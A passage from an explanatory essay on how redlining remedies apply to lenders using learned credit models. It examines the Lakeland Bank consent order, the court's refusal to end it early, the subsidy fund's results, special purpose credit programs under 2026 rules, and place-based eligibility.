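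If they are right, fewer exams will mean less testing even where the law has not changed. Before it amended Regulation B, the CFPB announced in a memo that it would not pursue redlining or bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence". When a lender uses a learned model, there is rarely any other kind of evidence. Prosecutors also get cases from exams. According to Midpage's case summary *United States v. ESSA Bank & Trust* (2025), the Justice Department sued a Pennsylvania bank for redlining after an FDIC exam led to a referral.

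Venable expects mortgage lenders to keep testing but thinks some other lenders may cut back, despite the chance of a stricter administration later. A law requiring lenders to test their models and keep the results would be more durable than an exam program, because an agency could not cancel it with a memo.

### The Lakeland settlement

Lakeland's case shows how the government has used settlements to change a lender. The complaint alleged that Lakeland operated 39 branches in the Newark area over seven years, none of them in a majority-Black and Hispanic tract. The bank relied on its loan officers to find customers, and all but one of the officers had offices in mostly white neighborhoods. By 2015, the bank had identified in internal reviews the shortfall in applications from majority-Black and Hispanic neighborhoods, but it did not direct any marketing to those neighborhoods in Essex and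 Union counties until December 2020.

Lakeland neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It agreed to settle, and the court approved the terms in September 2022, a day after the government sued. Under the Justice Department's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank had to:

- put $12 million into a fund to subsidize home loans in majority-Black and Hispanic tracts, with up to $15,000 for each borrower;
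- open two branches in such tracts and assign at least four loan officers to seek applications there;
- spend $150,000 a year on advertising, outreach and financial education, and $400,000 in total on partnerships with community groups.

The order was to last five years, or longer if the bank had not spent the subsidy fund by then. Lakeland merged with Provident Bank in 2024, and Provident took over Lakeland's obligations.

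In May 2025, after the change of administration, the Justice Department asked the court to end the Lakeland order more than two years early. It had made similar requests in other cases, and National Mortgage News' *Judge rejects DOJ's bid to end bank's redlining settlement* counted five early terminations among the Biden administration's 15 redlining settlements. Three fair-housing groups opposed the request, and Judge Claire Cecchi let them take part in the case.

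Lakeland Bank's *Defendant's Memorandum in Support of the United States' Unopposed Motion to Terminate* (2026) argued that the bank had substantially complied and had promised to finish the work, and that staying under the order hurt its reputation and took up staff time. On July 31, 2026, Cecchi refused the request. Banking Dive quotes the opinion: "A promise to reach substantial compliance in the future is not substantial compliance." About $4.2 million of the fund was still unspent, the bank had another year of outreach to do, and it had to keep both branches open until the order ended.

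The refusal was "without prejudice" (Orrick, *District court denies early termination of redlining consent order against New Jersey*, 2026), so the government can ask again. But it did not appeal when another judge refused to end the ESSA order in 2025, according to DiFilippo's *Judge blocks bid to end oversight of bank accused of discrimination* (2026).

A court order is therefore harder for a new administration to undo than an exam program, but someone may need to defend it in court. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Court denies early termination of Lakeland Bank redlining consent order* (2026) reports that the government won early termination of orders against four banks, including Trustmark and Ameris, before community groups began to object. The groups then opposed the government's requests in the ESSA, Townstone and Lakeland cases, and judges rejected all three requests.

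### Did the subsidies change lending?

By January 1, 2026, Lakeland's fund had spent $7,725,000 on 515 loans, the $15,000 maximum for each. The bank had made about 152 loans in these tracts during the seven years covered by the complaint. Its lending there rose from about 22 loans a year to almost 160.

The fund is also large enough to cover the original shortfall in loans. If Lakeland had made 20 percent of its earlier loans in these tracts, as its peers did, it would have made about 630 more. At $15,000 per loan, the $12 million fund will support 800 loans. News From The States' *Feds slam N.J. bank for discriminatory lending, reach $13M settlement* reports that the government estimated discrimination had prevented about $120 million in loans.

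These figures are good evidence that the bank changed its behavior, but weaker evidence that residents got more credit. Some of the 515 borrowers might have found a mortgage elsewhere. Lakeland's peers made more than 26,000 loans in the same tracts over the seven years, or about 3,800 a year, so even 160 additional loans could be hard to detect in the total. The merger with Provident also changed the bank's size. A proper test would compare total lending in these tracts with total lending in similar tracts outside the settlement area.

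The borrowers probably gained even if they could have borrowed elsewhere. The bank says its program's rates average 1.4 percentage points below the market rate, saving each borrower more than $150,000 over the life of the loan, on top of the $15,000. It estimates the total cost over eight years at about $77 million. That estimate is probably much too high, because it is almost exactly 515 times the lifetime saving per borrower, and the bank expects the average loan to last only eight years.

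Such a settlement would do less for Morgan. Under the Lakeland order, an applicant qualifies for a subsidy only after meeting the bank's underwriting standards. If those standards included a model that used the tract default rate, the bank could reject Morgan before Morgan qualified for the subsidy. Outreach would bring in more applicants from the same tract, but the bank would reject many of them too, based on the model.

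The order allows the bank to adopt more flexible standards but does not require it to. It does require standards in majority-Black and Hispanic tracts to be "no less favorable" than in mostly white ones. Morgan's lender could argue that it meets this requirement because it uses the same formula everywhere. A settlement with a lender that uses a model to make decisions should therefore specify what happens to location features and require a comparison of approvals before and after the change.

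### Special purpose credit programs

Lakeland delivered its subsidies through a special purpose credit program. ECOA allows lenders to create these programs for groups of people who would otherwise be refused credit or offered worse terms. A program can change the lender's decision without changing the credit model. If Morgan's lender approved eligible applicants with an estimated risk of up to 7.5 percent instead of 6, it could approve Morgan, whose estimated risk is 7 percent. It could also charge Morgan less than it normally charges at that level of risk.

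Since July 2026, Regulation B has barred for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special purpose credit programs. Venable explains that these lenders may still use some other protected characteristics, such as age or income from public assistance, if they have a written plan and evidence that the characteristic would have kept each borrower from getting the credit without the program. This would be hard to prove even for one borrower. Programs run by nonprofits and governments face few changes.

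The CFPB has also withdrawn its 2020 guidance on designing such programs, calling it "now outdated", according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Statement Condemning Federal Rollback of Special Purpose Credit Programs*, objects that ECOA itself lets financial companies offer these programs. It does, but it protects for-profit programs only if they meet standards set by regulation, so the CFPB has some power to restrict them. Courts will have to decide whether that power extends to banning race as a criterion altogether.

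The fair-housing groups in the Lakeland case argued that the government was trying to outlaw the same remedy it described as lasting. They made this argument in the Public Interest Law Center's *Amici Curiae's Brief in Reply to United States' and Defendant's Briefs* (2026), filed while the CFPB's rule was still a proposal.

### Using place to direct help

A lender can also base eligibility on a home's location instead of the buyer's characteristics. Lakeland's order subsidized qualified buyers of any race who bought homes in majority-Black and Hispanic tracts. The 2026 rule does not include location among its prohibited criteria. But a lender that picks tracts by their racial makeup could still face a claim that it used them as proxies with the intention of "advantaging" a group.

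Regulators define redlining as giving people unequal terms because of the race of an area's residents. Lakeland's fund also treats buyers differently because of who lives in an area. It gives up to $15,000 to someone who buys in Morgan's tract and nothing to someone who buys in Ellis's. Anyone who thinks lenders should never consider a neighborhood's racial makeup has to object to the fund as well as to redlining.

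The two can be reconciled if the objection to redlining is that it penalizes people for facts about their neighbors. A lender that uses a tract's default rate to predict how Morgan will behave may be wrong about Morgan. The fund does not depend on such a prediction. It directs money to the places a lender allegedly avoided, and the tract accurately identifies those places. This defense is strongest when the lender is correcting its own conduct. A lender with no history of avoiding these neighborhoods would need another reason for choosing them.

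It would be safer to choose tracts based on the lender's own record, for example, those where its share of loans fell furthest below its peers'. In Lakeland's case, this would probably have selected many of the same tracts without using race. Choosing lower-income tracts is another option, but it would leave out middle-income Black neighborhoods.

Place-based help also misses some of the people it is meant for. Under Lakeland's terms, Ellis could get $15,000 for buying in Morgan's tract, but Morgan would get nothing for buying in Ellis's. The fund could encourage Black families to stay where they are while some of the money goes to newcomers. If eligibility depended on where applicants live now instead of where they want to buy, Morgan could use the subsidy to move.

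### Which remedies carry over

The table compares the remedies that regulators, legislatures and courts developed for redlining, including the bans on location inputs.

| Remedy | What it needs | Does it carry over to a learned model? | What must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on location inputs | A definition of the banned inputs | Partly, because other inputs can carry the same information | Test inputs in combination |
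| Public loan data | Each applicant's race and the property's tract | Partly, because the data show a gap but not its cause | Add results with and without location features, and cover other kinds of loan |
| Community Reinvestment Act | Assessment areas and loan counts | Yes for a bank's total lending, but not for other lenders | Assess lenders wherever they lend, and include nonbanks |
| Fair-lending exams | Examiners with access to models and staff | Yes | Look beyond single inputs, say how much accuracy a lender may have to give up, and make testing a legal duty |
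| Branches and outreach | Money and staff | Very little, because the model may refuse the new applicants | Correct the model first |
| Loan subsidy fund | Money and a rule for choosing borrowers or tracts | Only for applicants the model approves | Reassess applicants whom a location feature caused the lender to refuse |
| Special purpose credit program | A written plan and lawful eligibility criteria | Yes, by changing the risk limit or the price | Replace race with other criteria at for-profit lenders, and correct the model for everyone outside the program |
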